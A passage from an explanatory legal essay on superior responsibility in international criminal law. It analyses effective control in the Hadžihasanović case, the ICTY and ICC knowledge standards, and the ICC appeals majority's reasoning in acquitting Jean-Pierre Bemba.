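- starting an investigation or prosecution, which may only mean sending a report to someone who can act on it;
- appointing people. In the post-war Roechling case, a steelworks manager had appointed the chief of the works police, and the ICTY judges noted this in explaining why he had more than influence over how deported workers were treated.

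A court must decide whether the accused had the power to prevent crimes, to punish them or to start measures that would lead to punishment. The power to report crimes means little on its own, because even a camp doctor with no authority over the perpetrators can write to a prosecutor. It matters when the person reporting is senior to the perpetrators and the report is likely to lead to proceedings.

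### The El Mujahedin detachment

General Hadžihasanović commanded the Bosnian army's 3rd Corps from November 1992 until 1 November 1993. The El Mujahedin detachment, a unit of foreign and local Muslim volunteers, officially came into existence in his area on 13 August 1993. On 19 October its members abducted five Croat and Serb civilians and took them to the detachment's camp at Orašac. They mistreated the prisoners, and two days later they killed one of them, Dragan Popović.

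In 2006 the trial judges sentenced Hadžihasanović to five years in prison, in part for failing to prevent these crimes. They thought he had effective control because the detachment carried out his orders, fought in his corps's operations and answered to no other authority. The appeal judges rejected each of these reasons and reversed the convictions over Orašac. They did not decide whether he had legal authority over the detachment, because without effective control he could not be held responsible as a superior anyway.

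The evidence on orders was mixed. On 28 August Hadžihasanović ordered the detachment to serve under one of his brigades, and it refused. On 6 September his deputy ordered it to serve under an operational group of the corps, and it fought alongside that group in several battles. It obeyed a third order in December, but by then Hadžihasanović had left. The appeal judges described the September order as an attempt to exercise control and not its "realisation", even though the detachment carried it out. They reasoned that Muslim fighters had also joined the corps's battles before August, when even the trial judges thought that they were only cooperating with it. Because the fighters already wanted to fight, the judges did not accept that obeying an order to do so proved that the relationship had changed.

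Some evidence pointed towards subordination. In October another commander asked to borrow part of the detachment. Its representatives had told him they were willing to fight but believed they needed an order from the corps. Hadžihasanović replied that the detachment was still attached to the operational group and engaged in combat. The judges accepted that the detachment fought within the framework set by the corps, but found that this did not show Hadžihasanović could prevent or punish its crimes.

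Witnesses described the detachment as an ally that made its own decisions. Officers had to send negotiators to find out whether it would join an operation, and it sometimes left the battlefield without reporting what had happened. It lived in a separate camp, and the corps did not know who its members were. Fikret Čuskić, a brigade commander, said that they obeyed only the orders they agreed with, on the basis of "some signs of theirs or prayers or whatever". He blamed their independent behaviour in one operation for heavy losses in his own unit, which had 16 dead and 78 wounded that day.

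The trial judges had also reasoned that the corps was not forced to use these fighters, and that its commanders accepted full responsibility by doing so. The appeal judges accepted that the corps may have benefited from the detachment, and that this might support another form of responsibility if prosecutors charged it properly. But the benefit did not show that the fighters were the commanders' subordinates, because a commander can benefit from fighters he cannot discipline.

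The appeal judges also refused to infer "by process of elimination" that the corps controlled the detachment because no other authority did, since a unit may answer to nobody but itself. The trial judges' findings suggested that Muslim clerics had more influence over the detachment than the corps did. On 23 October its members abducted one of the corps's soldiers because he had drunk alcohol. They ignored an order to free him, and his brigade got him back only after the Mufti of Travnik, a senior cleric, passed on its threat of an attack on the camp.

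The only evidence of punishment was that a court in Travnik had tried a member of the detachment for driving a woman out of her village. Nothing showed that the corps had brought the case, and the victim's husband or the civilian police might have done so.

### Using force against one's own men

The trial judges believed that Hadžihasanović could have rescued the hostages by attacking the camp. His officers had already tried almost everything else. They had warned the detachment not to take hostages, but it abducted six civilians on 15 October and five more after the officers threatened to attack. An officer delivered an order to free the hostages, the corps sought help from clerics and international organisations, and on 29 October it threatened force again. The last hostage left the camp on 7 December.

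The appeal judges did not accept, as a general rule, Hadžihasanović's argument that a commander who has to attack a group to stop its crimes cannot have effective control over it. A superior may lawfully use force against subordinates who are committing crimes, as long as he respects the rules on proportionality and precautions, and his ability to use force may even show that he has control. The judges gave the example of Vahid Karavelić, commander of the Bosnian army's 1st Corps, who attacked some of his subordinates at the end of 1993.

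They distinguished this from the attack that the trial judges had expected Hadžihasanović to launch. That attack would have been much more than a police operation against a few unruly soldiers, because the detachment had automatic rifles and rocket launchers and would probably have fought back. The hostages might also have died. The judges compared such an attack to freeing hostages from an enemy force.

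Without this distinction, a general would have effective control over any enemy unit he could defeat. The judges looked instead at the relationship between the corps and the detachment, which they thought was "quite close to overt hostility". They concluded that no reasonable court could have found effective control proved beyond reasonable doubt, a much firmer conclusion than they had reached about Delić.

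It is harder to say when a commander has lost effective control. If thirty soldiers barricade themselves in a barracks, their colonel probably still has effective control when he can send military police to arrest them, but probably not when he needs artillery. The judges said that courts must decide this case by case, so a commander facing a mutiny cannot be sure whether he still has effective control.

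### Does the rule reward chaos?

The obvious criticism of this outcome is that it gives commanders a reason to avoid taking control of dangerous units. A general who trains his troops, keeps lists of their names and punishes offenders creates evidence of his own control. If he instead invites armed volunteers to fight beside him, lets them live in their own camp and never asks who they are, he gets their help in battle without the liability. The contrast is awkward in the 2008 judgment, which upheld the finding that Hadžihasanović had failed in his duty over prisoners whom his own soldiers mistreated at a music school in Zenica, but cleared him over the much less disciplined El Mujahedin detachment.

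A court cannot fairly punish someone for failing to do what he was unable to do. The majority of the US Supreme Court made a similar point in Yamashita's case when it referred to measures within a commander's power. If judges dropped that limit, they would convict generals for the behaviour of people who did not obey them, which would be close to liability for rank alone.

Superiors in disorganized forces are also liable more often than the criticism suggests. Mucić ran an improvised prison without an appointment, and the judges convicted him because the guards obeyed him. A militia leader whose gunmen have no uniforms or written orders is in the same position if they obey him. A commander also cannot escape responsibility for earlier crimes by letting discipline collapse. ICTY judges have said that a superior can fail to use only the powers he has, so a colonel who ignores the first killings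 while he can still punish the killers is responsible for that failure. He may avoid liability under this doctrine for killings his men commit after they stop obeying him.

Lowering the threshold to substantial influence would not be a good solution, because it would extend liability to people who never commanded anyone. The Mufti of Travnik could get a message through to the detachment when the army's orders had failed. Under the prosecution's theory in the Čelebići appeal, this cleric, who had no power to discipline anyone, might have been a criminal suspect for not doing more to save Popović.

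The criticism is strongest in the case of a commander who chooses to fight alongside a unit that he knows he cannot control. Hadžihasanović could have refused to use the detachment, but command responsibility does not punish the choice to use it. Prosecutors would need another charge, such as aiding murder by supplying the unit with weapons. A general who armed the fighters only to hold his front line would have a stronger defence to that charge at the ICC than at the ICTY, because the ICC requires that he acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

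## How much must a superior have known?

Every international criminal court can convict a superior who knew of his subordinates' crimes and did nothing, but they differ on when to convict one who did not know. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals asked whether he *had reason to know*. The ICC asks whether a military commander *should have known*, which some of its judges have read as a duty to go and find out.

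### Proving that a superior knew

Superiors on trial seldom admit that they knew of the crimes, so prosecutors usually have to prove it from circumstances. The trial judges of the ICC (2016) listed relevant circumstances when they convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had fought in the Central African Republic: the number, type, place and time of the crimes; the number of troops involved; whether the methods were similar each time; and the commander's rank, location and means of communication. They also counted press coverage if the commander was aware of it, which his reaction to it could show.

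Even if nobody can show that the camp colonel read the doctor's report, a court could conclude that he knew about the beatings if his guards beat forty prisoners over two months, always in the same hut, a short walk from his bedroom. He may well not have known if they beat one prisoner on a night when he was away.

That conclusion has to be the only reasonable one on the evidence, and it must concern the accused himself. It is not enough that his staff knew, or that everyone in the capital was talking about the crimes. The ICC (2009) was similarly strict when its pre-trial judges decided whether to send Bemba to trial. Prosecutors argued that he knew of the crimes, and intended them, partly because he was in regular contact with Ange-Félix Patassé, the Central African president, who had received reports of rape and pillaging. The two men had spoken by telephone at least twice, but the witnesses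 could not say what they had discussed apart from Patassé's first request for troops, and the judges would not speculate about the rest.

Prosecutors do not have to show that the commander knew the perpetrators' names or every detail of each crime. The 2009 judges also accepted, following an ICTY trial chamber, that prosecutors could prove knowledge by showing that the commander belonged to an organised structure with established reporting and monitoring. This is reasonable because information travels up a working chain of command. An officer who insists on weekly reports therefore creates evidence against himself that he could avoid by never asking for any.

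When a superior learned of a crime matters too. The IRMCT collection includes a passage from the Hadžihasanović appeal about the general's co-accused, Amir Kubura, whose soldiers plundered the town of Vareš in November 1993. Anything Kubura learned during the looting was relevant to his duty to prevent the rest of it.

### Information that gives notice

The ICTY's leading ruling on superiors who did not know of their subordinates' crimes came in the Čelebići appeal, where it affected nobody's verdict. The trial judges had acquitted Zejnil Delalić because he was not a superior, so his state of mind made no difference. Prosecutors still challenged the trial judges' definition of the required knowledge, and the appeal judges agreed to rule on it because it mattered for other trials.

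The prosecutors argued that "had reason to know" covered a commander who lacked information because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. They did not ask for strict liability, and they limited the duty to information he could reasonably access. Even Hazim Delić, one of the accused, agreed that customary law obliged commanders to keep themselves informed, although he argued that the tribunal's Statute was narrower.

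The judges rejected the prosecutors' rule, which in their view came close to convicting people on the basis of strict liability or negligence. They reasoned that the Statute punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish crimes, and that neglecting to acquire knowledge "does not feature in the provision as a separate offence". An army may discipline a commander who sets up no monitoring system, but that failure alone does not make him a criminal. The judges made an exception for a commander who had the means to find out about the crimes and deliberately chose not to, because a court may presume that he knew.

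They also had to explain the post-war trials, because judges in several of them had written of a duty to know. They answered that the convicted men had in fact received some warning. Field Marshal List had been sent reports. The industrialist Roechling could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his works. The SS officer Mummenthey, who managed businesses that used concentration camp labour, had pleaded ignorance, but the evidence showed that he knew.

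This explanation works for List but less well for Yamashita. The appeal judges said the officers in Manila had implied that Yamashita had enough notice to require an investigation, since the atrocities were widespread and went on for months. The officers may have thought so, but they did not write it. The appeal judges discussed Admiral Toyoda's trial only in a footnote. His judges had applied a test of ordinary diligence, which the appeal judges suggested was not materially different from a duty to follow up general information. But ordinary diligence may require a commander to investigate even when nothing has warned him.

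The appeal judges rejected a duty to seek information, and they set a low threshold for the information a superior must have. The trial judges had required "some specific information". The appeal judges said they upheld that ruling, but they accepted "some general information". It can be oral or written, it need not come from a reporting system, and it need not mention any particular crime. One of their examples was a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. They said only that such a commander "may" have the required knowledge, depending on his situation. Without that qualification, the example would put a great many commanders on notice.

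The superior also need not have read the information, as long as it was available to him. Captain Medina's admission to the lie-detector examiner would have seriously weakened his defense under this rule.

### The Blaškić trial judges

Between the Čelebići trial and the appeal, other ICTY judges had taken a view much closer to the prosecutors'. When they convicted Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in Bosnia, in March 2000, they wrote that a court cannot hold a commander's ignorance against him if he has exercised due diligence, but that ignorance is no defence when it results from "negligence in the discharge of his duties".

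*The ICC Appeals Chamber's Bemba Judgment*, an ICC Forum comment on Bemba's later acquittal, describes how the judges drew on the trials held after the Second World War. They would convict a commander who should have known of an offence and whose failure to use the means available to him to learn of it was a criminal dereliction. Parks had proposed almost the same formula in 1973.

The appeal judges rejected this reading in July 2004. According to ICC Forum, they held that negligence was not enough and that the Čelebići appeal had "settled the issue". The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges also applied the Čelebići test in the Bagilishema case.

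### When one crime warns of another

Milorad Krnojelac was in charge of guards at the KP Dom, a prison that held Muslim detainees. He saw one of his subordinates beat Ekrem Zeković, a detainee who had tried to escape. A beating is torture only if the person inflicting it has a prohibited purpose, such as punishment. The trial judges thought that seeing this one beating did not give Krnojelac reason to know that guards were beating other prisoners for such purposes.

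In *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović, Amir Kubura* (2008), the ICTY's appeal judges described how the tribunal had corrected this. The single beating did not prove that Krnojelac *knew* of other torture, but it could be "sufficiently alarming information" to alert him to the risk, which was enough to give him reason to know. He also knew that the prisoners were there because they were Muslim and that they were being mistreated, and his guards interrogated them frequently. The appeal judges in his case therefore convicted him of failing to prevent the torture that followed Zeković's beating and failing to investigate the torture that came before it.

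The trial judges in the Hadžihasanović case went further, writing that a superior who fails to punish a crime he knows of has reason to know of a "real and reasonable risk" that it will happen again. This was dangerous for Kubura, whose soldiers had plundered villages in the Ovnak area in June 1993, five months before they plundered Vareš. He objected that prosecutors had to prove he had information about the crimes in Vareš, and that knowing about the earlier looting was not enough.

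The appeal judges held that an unpunished crime does not automatically give a superior notice of later ones, and that a court that assumes it does makes an error of law. It may give notice in a particular case, especially when the later crimes are similar and the same group commits them. The appeal judges accepted that the trial judges had not made this error, because elsewhere in the trial judgment they had asked the right question. On this approach, a colonel who ignores a theft of cattle by his second company does not, for that reason alone, have reason to know that his fourth company will murder prisoners. He may well have reason to know that the second company will steal again.

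The ICC's pre-trial judges were also wary of inferring Bemba's state of mind from his troops' past conduct. Prosecutors pointed out that the troops had allegedly committed crimes in earlier operations, and one battalion appeared to have served in the Central African Republic both in 2001 and in 2002–2003, though under different commanders. The judges replied that earlier crimes did not make later ones certain. But they were deciding whether Bemba had intended the crimes, which requires far more than notice. Elsewhere in the same decision, they accepted that a failure to punish past crimes may indicate a future risk.

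### What "should have known" adds

The 2009 judges called "should have known" a form of negligence and said that it differed from "had reason to know". They read it to mean that a commander must actively find out what his troops are doing, and must inquire "regardless of the availability of information at the time". They concluded from the drafting records that the drafters intended to be stricter with military commanders than with civilian superiors.

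However, they defined the standard by quoting the due-diligence passage from the Blaškić trial, without mentioning that the appeal judges had rejected it nearly five years earlier. International Justice Monitor, a website that covered Bemba's trial, called this a methodological error serious enough to cast suspicion on everything in the decision about his knowledge. That seems too harsh, because the Blaškić appeal judges had rejected the passage as an interpretation of "had reason to know". It can still be a good definition of "should have known", which is different wording in a different legal text.

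The pre-trial judges created a bigger difficulty when they explained how to apply the duty. They said a court may consider a suspect to have known if he had general information that put him on notice and justified further inquiry. This is the Čelebići test, and a commander who had heard nothing would not meet it. The judges gave it only as one example, so it does not cancel the duty to inquire. But they declined to explain how the two standards differ, and it remains unclear how hard a commander must look when nothing seems wrong.

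The trial judges could have answered that question. They had warned the parties that they might consider, as an alternative to actual knowledge, whether Bemba should have known of the crimes. In the ICC's 2016 judgment they found that he actually knew, so they did not need to discuss the alternative. The defence's *Appellant Brief* (2016) argued that they had confused the two standards anyway.

The appeal did not settle the meaning of "should have known" either. In the ICC's 2018 *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, the majority acquitted him mainly on the question of what measures he had taken, and two judges dissented.

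### Four colonels

The table below compares the standards on the same facts. In each row, guards have beaten prisoners over several weeks, and the colonel has effective control over the guards but does nothing. The last column follows the 2009 reading of the Rome Statute.

| What the colonel had | Actual knowledge | Had reason to know | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of the beatings, which he read | Proved | Met | Met |
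| The same report, unread on his desk | Not proved by the report alone | Met, because the information was available to him | Met |
| Rumours of beatings; he made no inquiry | Not proved by rumours alone, though they may support an inference | Met if the rumours were alarming enough to call for an inquiry | Met in all but unusual cases |
| No reporting system, and no news of any kind | Not proved | Not met, unless he deliberately avoided finding out | Met if ordinary diligence would have revealed the beatings |

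The ICTY and ICC standards lead to the same result for the two reports and nearly the same result for the rumours. Under the ICTY's rule, talk that prisoners limp to the infirmary every morning would oblige the colonel to investigate, but talk that the night shift is "a bit rough" might not. The two courts would clearly reach different results only for the fourth colonel, who successfully arranged to hear nothing.

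A fifth colonel receives regular reports that leave out his subordinates' crimes. International Justice Monitor (2010) expected Bemba's lawyers to argue that he had stayed in Congo during the campaign and had met his duty to know by receiving regular reports from the field, which did not mention the alleged crimes. Under the Čelebići rule, such reports would not put him on notice, though a radio broadcast might. Under the 2009 reading, the argument works only if he had no reason to distrust the reports. A diligent colonel whose only written reports on the night shift come from the night-shift sergeant would occasionally talk to the doctor as well.

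### Rewarding ignorance or punishing carelessness

Some lawyers prefer the ICC's wording because of cases like the fourth colonel's. Under the ICTY's rule, neglecting his job left him better off than organising it would have, because any reports he received could have convicted him. The exception for deliberate ignorance helps less than it seems to. Lazy commanders and those who avoid reports on purpose both have none on file, so prosecutors would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

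How much the difference between the standards matters depends on how often commanders hear nothing. Under the ICTY's rule, general information is enough to put a commander on notice, so the rule protects him only if he knew almost nothing. That is hard to believe in a prison camp where guards beat people for weeks, because there are injuries, deaths to record and staff who gossip. Ignorance is easier to believe when a distant unit commits a single massacre in one morning, but negligence is also hard to prove then, since even a careful commander might not have heard in time to prevent it. The difference matters more for his duty to punish the killers afterwards, because a working reporting system would have told him within days.

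The opposing objection is that "should have known" turns carelessness into responsibility for murder or rape. In the 2009 decision, for example, the judges refused to send Bemba to trial as a co-perpetrator because the evidence showed, at most, that he had foreseen the crimes as a possibility and accepted the risk. Yet under their reading of Article 28, a commander who had foreseen nothing could answer for the same murders if he had negligently failed to learn of them.

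Defenders of the ICC's standard can reply that a commander, unlike a co-perpetrator, answers for a duty that comes with his post. Judges can also give him a lighter sentence to reflect his lesser fault. The judges in the Hadžihasanović appeal said, according to the IRMCT extracts, that the gravity of a superior's offence depends on his own conduct as well as on the subordinates' crimes. A lighter sentence addresses the complaint about years in prison, but not the complaint that a careless officer may appear in the record beside people convicted of intending the killings.

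Much depends on how careless the superior must have been. The 2009 judges' phrase about a superior who had "merely been negligent" came from a submission by the human rights organisation Amnesty International. The Čelebići prosecutors had wanted to convict only for a *serious* dereliction, and the Blaškić trial judges had written of a *criminal* one. With such a threshold, ICC judges could convict the colonel who gave prisoners and staff no way to report abuse, and acquit one whose sergeant skipped a week's report. Article 28 does not require this reading, but its reference to the circumstances at the time leaves room for it. This reading would answer most of the objection to punishing negligence, and it would not protect the fourth colonel.

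The ICTY's judges had to apply existing customary law, whereas the states that wrote the Rome Statute were making law for future crimes and could ask more of commanders. The Čelebići judges could therefore have been right about the law of 1992 even if the ICC's rule is the better one for judging commanders today.

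## How much must a superior do, and why was Jean-Pierre Bemba acquitted?

A superior who knows of his subordinates' crimes, or whom a court treats as knowing, must take the steps within his power that the circumstances call for. He does not have to succeed or try everything. In June 2018, appeal judges at the ICC applied this rule and acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two. Bemba had ordered inquiries into crimes by his militia in the Central African Republic, and the militia's court martial had tried a few of its soldiers. The five judges mostly agreed on the rule but disagreed about the evidence and about how readily an appeal court should overturn trial judges' findings.

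### Preventing, stopping and punishing

Under the Rome Statute, a commander must take measures to prevent or "repress" crimes, or submit the matter to authorities who can investigate and prosecute. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case read "repress" as covering both stopping a crime under way and punishing it afterwards. Suppose a battalion commander hears on Monday that one of his platoons plans to rob a village on Tuesday. He can confine the platoon to barracks. If he first hears on Tuesday, during the robbery, he must stop it. If he first hears on Wednesday, he can only discipline the soldiers or send the case to a prosecutor.

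If a commander hears on Monday that his subordinates plan to rob a village on Tuesday, but only arrests them on Wednesday, he has punished them but failed to prevent the crime. If he stops Tuesday's robbery but ignores one from the week before, he has failed to punish the earlier one. The word "or" in the Statute therefore doesn't let him choose between preventing and punishing crimes.

In the Hadžihasanović appeal, ICTY judges accepted discipline plus a report to a municipal prosecutor as enough, but they did not rule that these two steps always are. What counts as enough is mainly a question of evidence, as two ICC judges noted, following ICTY rulings, in the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2018). A week's detention may be a fair response to a minor theft but a grossly inadequate one to a murder, and a militia leader without courts cannot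 do what a general with military prosecutors can.

### What Bemba did about the crimes

Bemba had founded the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a political party with its own army, based in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Around 26 October 2002 its soldiers entered the Central African Republic to help President Ange-Félix Patassé put down a rebellion by General François Bozizé. They stayed until 15 March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians.

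The trial judges counted eight measures that Bemba took in response, which are listed in the ICC's appeal judgment. In early November he visited the country and met Patassé and General Cissé, the United Nations representative there. Later that month he gave a speech to his troops. The other measures were two sets of letters and the four proceedings below.

| Proceeding | What happened | The trial judges' criticism |
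|---|---|---|
| Mondonga Inquiry, from the first days of the operation | Produced a case file on Lieutenant Willy Bomengo and other soldiers arrested in Bangui for pillaging | Did not question suspects about murder, pursue reports of rape or examine commanders' responsibility |
| Court martial at Gbadolite, December 2002 | Tried Bomengo and others; Bemba received the report of their conviction | Tried only seven soldiers, for taking minor items and small sums |
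| Zongo Commission, late December 2002 | Questioned witnesses in Zongo, on the Congolese side of the border | Covered only pillaging and only Zongo; all its members were MLC officials |
| Sibut Mission, late February 2003 | Sent reporters to interview people in Sibut | Chose few interviewees, several linked to Patassé's government, while armed MLC soldiers moved among them |

Bemba wrote to Cissé on 4 January 2003. Cissé offered to take part in any investigation and noted that the Central African Republic and Chad had agreed to set up a commission of inquiry. In February the human rights federation FIDH published a report on war crimes in the Central African Republic, based partly on interviews with victims. Bemba told FIDH's president that he had ordered an inquiry and offered to cooperate. The president replied that he had serious doubts about the independence of the MLC's trials and that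 FIDH had already taken the matter to the ICC.

After hearing 77 witnesses over almost four years, the ICC's trial judges convicted Bemba on 21 March 2016, as a military commander, of murder, rape and pillaging. Three months later they sentenced him to 18 years in prison. They called his measures "a grossly inadequate response" to what he knew. In their view he could have trained and supervised his troops properly, investigated genuinely, given clearer orders, moved units away from civilians, dismissed offenders and shared information with the Central African authorities. He could also have withdrawn his troops, which he considered in November 2002 but did only in March 2003, and then for political reasons.

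Bemba's lawyers replied that the commanders convicted by international courts had almost always taken no measures at all, taken part in the crimes, or been present at them. They argued that Bemba had at least done something, and that the trial judges were judging him against a list of measures drawn up in hindsight.

### Which crimes were in the charges?

Bemba raised six grounds of appeal. The three judges in the majority thought two points settled the case and left the rest undecided. On the first point, the scope of the charges, they relied on a rule that a verdict may not go beyond the "facts and circumstances" that the charges describe.

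The prosecutors had charged crimes by MLC soldiers anywhere in the Central African Republic during the whole operation, and listed individual murders, rapes and lootings with the words "include, but are not limited to". After the pre-trial judges sent the case to trial, the prosecutors added more such acts in other documents, and the trial judges convicted Bemba of some of those too. The majority held that charges covering a country of more than 600,000 square kilometres and a period of over four months were too broad, and that only the individual acts were specific enough. The prosecutors therefore could not add new acts without amending the charges.

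The court excluded two of the three murders from the case, leaving one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It discontinued the proceedings on the excluded acts rather than acquitting Bemba of them. The majority based its ruling on how the prosecutors had framed this case, and left open whether they could add individual acts later in other cases.

The two dissenting judges, Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, would have kept all the acts. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), they thought prosecutors could charge mass crimes in broad terms when the accused had not committed them personally. The individual acts would serve as evidence for the wider charge, and the accused's rights to notice and to time to prepare would protect him. This approach suits cases against superiors fairly well, since prosecutors usually accuse a superior of months of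 neglect rather than of taking part in a particular rape. But if the list of acts is open-ended, a defendant cannot know when he has answered all of them.

### What the majority asked of a commander

The second point was the trial judges' finding that Bemba had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The majority held that a commander cannot be blamed for failing to do what he had no power to do, and need not use every conceivable measure. He may weigh costs and benefits, including the effect on military operations, and choose the least disruptive measure. A court must look at what he knew at the time and say concretely what he should have done.

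Prosecutors had argued that military disadvantage did not excuse a commander from taking a measure that was otherwise necessary and reasonable. The majority's wording is less lenient than it sounds, because it lets a commander choose the least disruptive measure only if he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. Nothing in the passage allows him to tolerate some rapes for the sake of an offensive. If military police at the checkpoints would stop a battalion from looting, he need not pull the battalion out of the line, but once the police have plainly failed, he can no longer rely on them.

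It is harder to say what a commander must do when only withdrawal would stop the crimes. Before the hearing in January 2018, the appeals judges asked the parties whether a commander must withdraw troops who are committing crimes, even if that probably means defeat. The majority did not answer this question, although the trial judges had called withdrawal a "key measure".

Monageng and Hofmański thought the words "necessary" and "reasonable" already expressed a commander's duty, but they accepted that the majority's statements might not be incorrect as such. They instead disputed the seven errors the majority then found.

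### A commander far from his troops

The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's position as "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country". An MLC witness had said that the Mondonga Inquiry included Central Africans because they knew the language and the addresses and could talk to local people more easily. The majority saw this testimony, which the trial judges had not mentioned, as evidence of practical limits on Bemba's power to investigate.

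The dissenters, however, concluded from the same testimony that the difficulty did not prevent an investigation, because including local members had solved it. Two of Bemba's inquiries had worked inside the Central African Republic at the height of the fighting, and he could not name any investigation that he had attempted and found impossible. The trial judges had also warned that this witness needed "particular caution", because he seemed to be playing down his own role.

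The dissenters have the stronger argument. Distance can limit what a commander is able to do, and a court should consider how. But Bemba could set up inquiries, convene a court martial and order his troops home, and the trial judges had found that he held ultimate disciplinary authority over them.

### The letter nobody produced

The trial judges said that Bemba had made no effort to refer the crimes to the Central African authorities. But he claimed that he had written to the country's prime minister asking for an international commission of inquiry. The prosecutors did not dispute this at trial, and the majority of the appeal judges held that the trial judges could not ignore an undisputed claim without giving clear reasons.

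Monageng and Hofmański noted that the defence witness who spoke of the letter had not seen it and could not recall what it was supposed to contain, and that nobody had produced a copy. They objected that the majority relied on the letter to overturn a conviction without deciding whether Bemba had sent it. The majority was right that the trial judges should have addressed the letter in at least a sentence. But doing so might not have changed the verdict, since Bemba would still have had to explain why his own inquiries left out rape and murder.

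### Good deeds for the wrong reasons

The trial judges had found that Bemba acted mainly to counter public allegations and repair the MLC's image. The majority thought this finding had influenced the trial judges' whole assessment of his measures. Looters are punished just the same if their commander's motive is to protect his army's reputation.

All five appeal judges agreed that motive can matter, because a commander has to act in good faith. The dissenters, Monageng and Hofmański, denied that the trial judges had treated it as decisive. On their reading, motive merely helped to explain why Bemba had taken these measures despite their shortcomings. The order of the trial judgment's reasoning supports the dissenters, because the trial judges found the measures grossly inadequate before saying that signs of insincerity "aggravated" the inadequacy. Yet the majority considered the treatment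 of motive an error and gave it more weight than almost any other, saying that it affected all the findings on measures.

### Who answers for a bad inquiry?

The trial judges had faulted the inquiries for their limited mandates and results. The majority replied that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must let it do its work. Before blaming him for its failings, a court must find that they were serious, that he knew of them, that he could have corrected them, and that he had the authority to do so. The trial judges had not made these findings, nor had they found that Bemba's measures were a sham.

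The test resembles the Hadžihasanović ruling, under which the general was not held responsible for the municipal prosecutor's inaction. But that prosecutor was outside the general's army, while the Zongo Commission consisted entirely of MLC officials, and its head sent Bemba a copy of the report. A court applying the four questions to that commission might well have found against Bemba.

The dissenters rejected the test itself because, in their view, Article 28 punishes a commander for what he failed to do, whether or not he caused an inquiry's defects. On that reading, if the inquiry leaves rape unexamined and he can order another, he has not yet taken all necessary and reasonable measures. This is persuasive where the commander knows about the gap, but the majority's test is fairer where he does not, because he has no reason to order a second inquiry.

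The majority also rejected the finding that Bemba had failed to empower other MLC officers to investigate. The trial judges had cited no evidence for it and had said elsewhere that commanders in the field had some disciplinary powers.

### Twenty crimes or five hundred

According to the majority, the trial judges had assessed Bemba's response to widespread crimes without estimating how many there were. Measures too weak to stop five hundred crimes might still be adequate for twenty. Much of the evidence that the crimes were widespread consisted of media reports and anonymous hearsay, and most of the specific crimes that prosecutors tried to prove took place early in the operation.

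This argument conflicts with the majority's own standard, which requires a court to assess measures in light of what the commander knew or should have known at the time. A commander who has received reports of widespread rape must respond to them, even if prosecutors later prove only some of the rapes. The argument is also weak for the remaining acts. Most of their victims had been raped, and the trial judges had found that the inquiries did not pursue rape. One of the remaining rapes took place on 5 March 2003, after all four proceedings had begun. The majority did not explain how Bemba's measures addressed those crimes.

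The dissenters reviewed the evidence themselves and saw no error in the finding that MLC soldiers committed many crimes throughout the operation. They objected that the majority had pointed to only five of the hundreds of items of evidence to argue that the trial judges' case for a widespread attack was weak.

### A measure he was not warned about

The trial judges had said that Bemba could have redeployed his troops to reduce contact with civilians, but the prosecutors had not mentioned this in the charges. Bemba argued that, had he known this was at issue, he would have shown that moving his men separately from the larger force they fought in could expose them to friendly fire. The majority held that an accused must know which facts the prosecutors rely on to show that he did too little, and that the trial judges should not have counted redeployment against Bemba.

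The prosecutors had replied that they needed to describe Bemba's failures but not every measure he could have taken, and that most items on the list, such as training troops and investigating crimes, are part of any commander's job. Redeployment is more specific, so the majority's ruling on it seems sound. That ruling alone could hardly have overturned the conviction, because it removed only one item from a long list.

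### How much doubt is enough?

International appeal judges usually defer to a trial court by asking whether any reasonable trial court could have made the disputed finding, as the ICTY's appeal judges did about Hazim Delić's acquittal. The majority in Bemba's case said that appeal judges should treat this deference "with extreme caution" and must overturn findings that "can reasonably be called into doubt".

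Monageng and Hofmański called this an unexplained departure from every earlier final appeal at the ICC. The trial judges had seen the witnesses testify and had worked with the evidence for years. The Statute also allows two trial judges to convict over the objection of a third. If a reasonable person's serious doubt were enough to reverse a verdict, a single dissent at trial would almost always lead to reversal. They added that the majority had reached its doubts after looking at a small fraction of the record.

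Two judges in the majority, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison (2018), replied in *Separate opinion* that appeal judges who ignored a failure to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt would be rubber-stamping convictions. They traced the evidence for the attack on civilians through a series of cross-references to a single very large footnote. Many of the sources there were hearsay, and some were unsworn statements a few lines long from people never questioned in court. They accepted that strict standards may free some guilty people and called this "the price that must be paid" for fairness.

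The majority's criticism of the evidence is specific and serious, but it is a weaker justification for the acquittal. The majority had written that appeal judges can send a badly reasoned finding back to the trial judges or order a new trial. It acquitted Bemba instead, saying that a proper assessment could not have led to the same conclusion. Several of the errors, though, were failures to consider a question at all, such as how much Bemba knew about the flaws in his inquiries. An unanswered question normally favours the accused in a criminal case, but the dissenters objected that the appeal judges had the record and did not try to answer these questions.

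### What the court did not decide

The majority expressed "concerns" about the findings that Bemba had effective control and knew of the crimes, but did not rule on either. The dissenters upheld both.

The passages about hearsay and the sacrifices that fairness requires come from two judges and are not binding. The third member of the majority, Chile Eboe-Osuji, agreed with the "essence" of the reasons and published his own six days later. *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji* (2018) opens with a quotation denying any built-in right to a guilty verdict and includes an appendix on military necessity. The judges also disagreed, in separate opinions, about whether a commander's failure must have caused the crimes.

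Bemba was not released on the day of his acquittal because the ICC had convicted him in a separate case of offences against the administration of justice, and other judges still had to decide his sentence.

### How lawyers received the ruling

In *Leila Sadat on Bemba Gombo Reversal*, the law professor Leila Sadat (2018) compared the ruling unfavourably with the Čelebići judgment, as she had expected the judges to examine the Statute and customary law in similar depth. She counted about 30 pages in the majority's judgment and the joint separate opinion together, but the judgment alone is 80 pages long. Her criticism still holds, because the majority's reasoning on necessary and reasonable measures takes up about 13 pages and cites little authority for a standard that later commanders will rely on.

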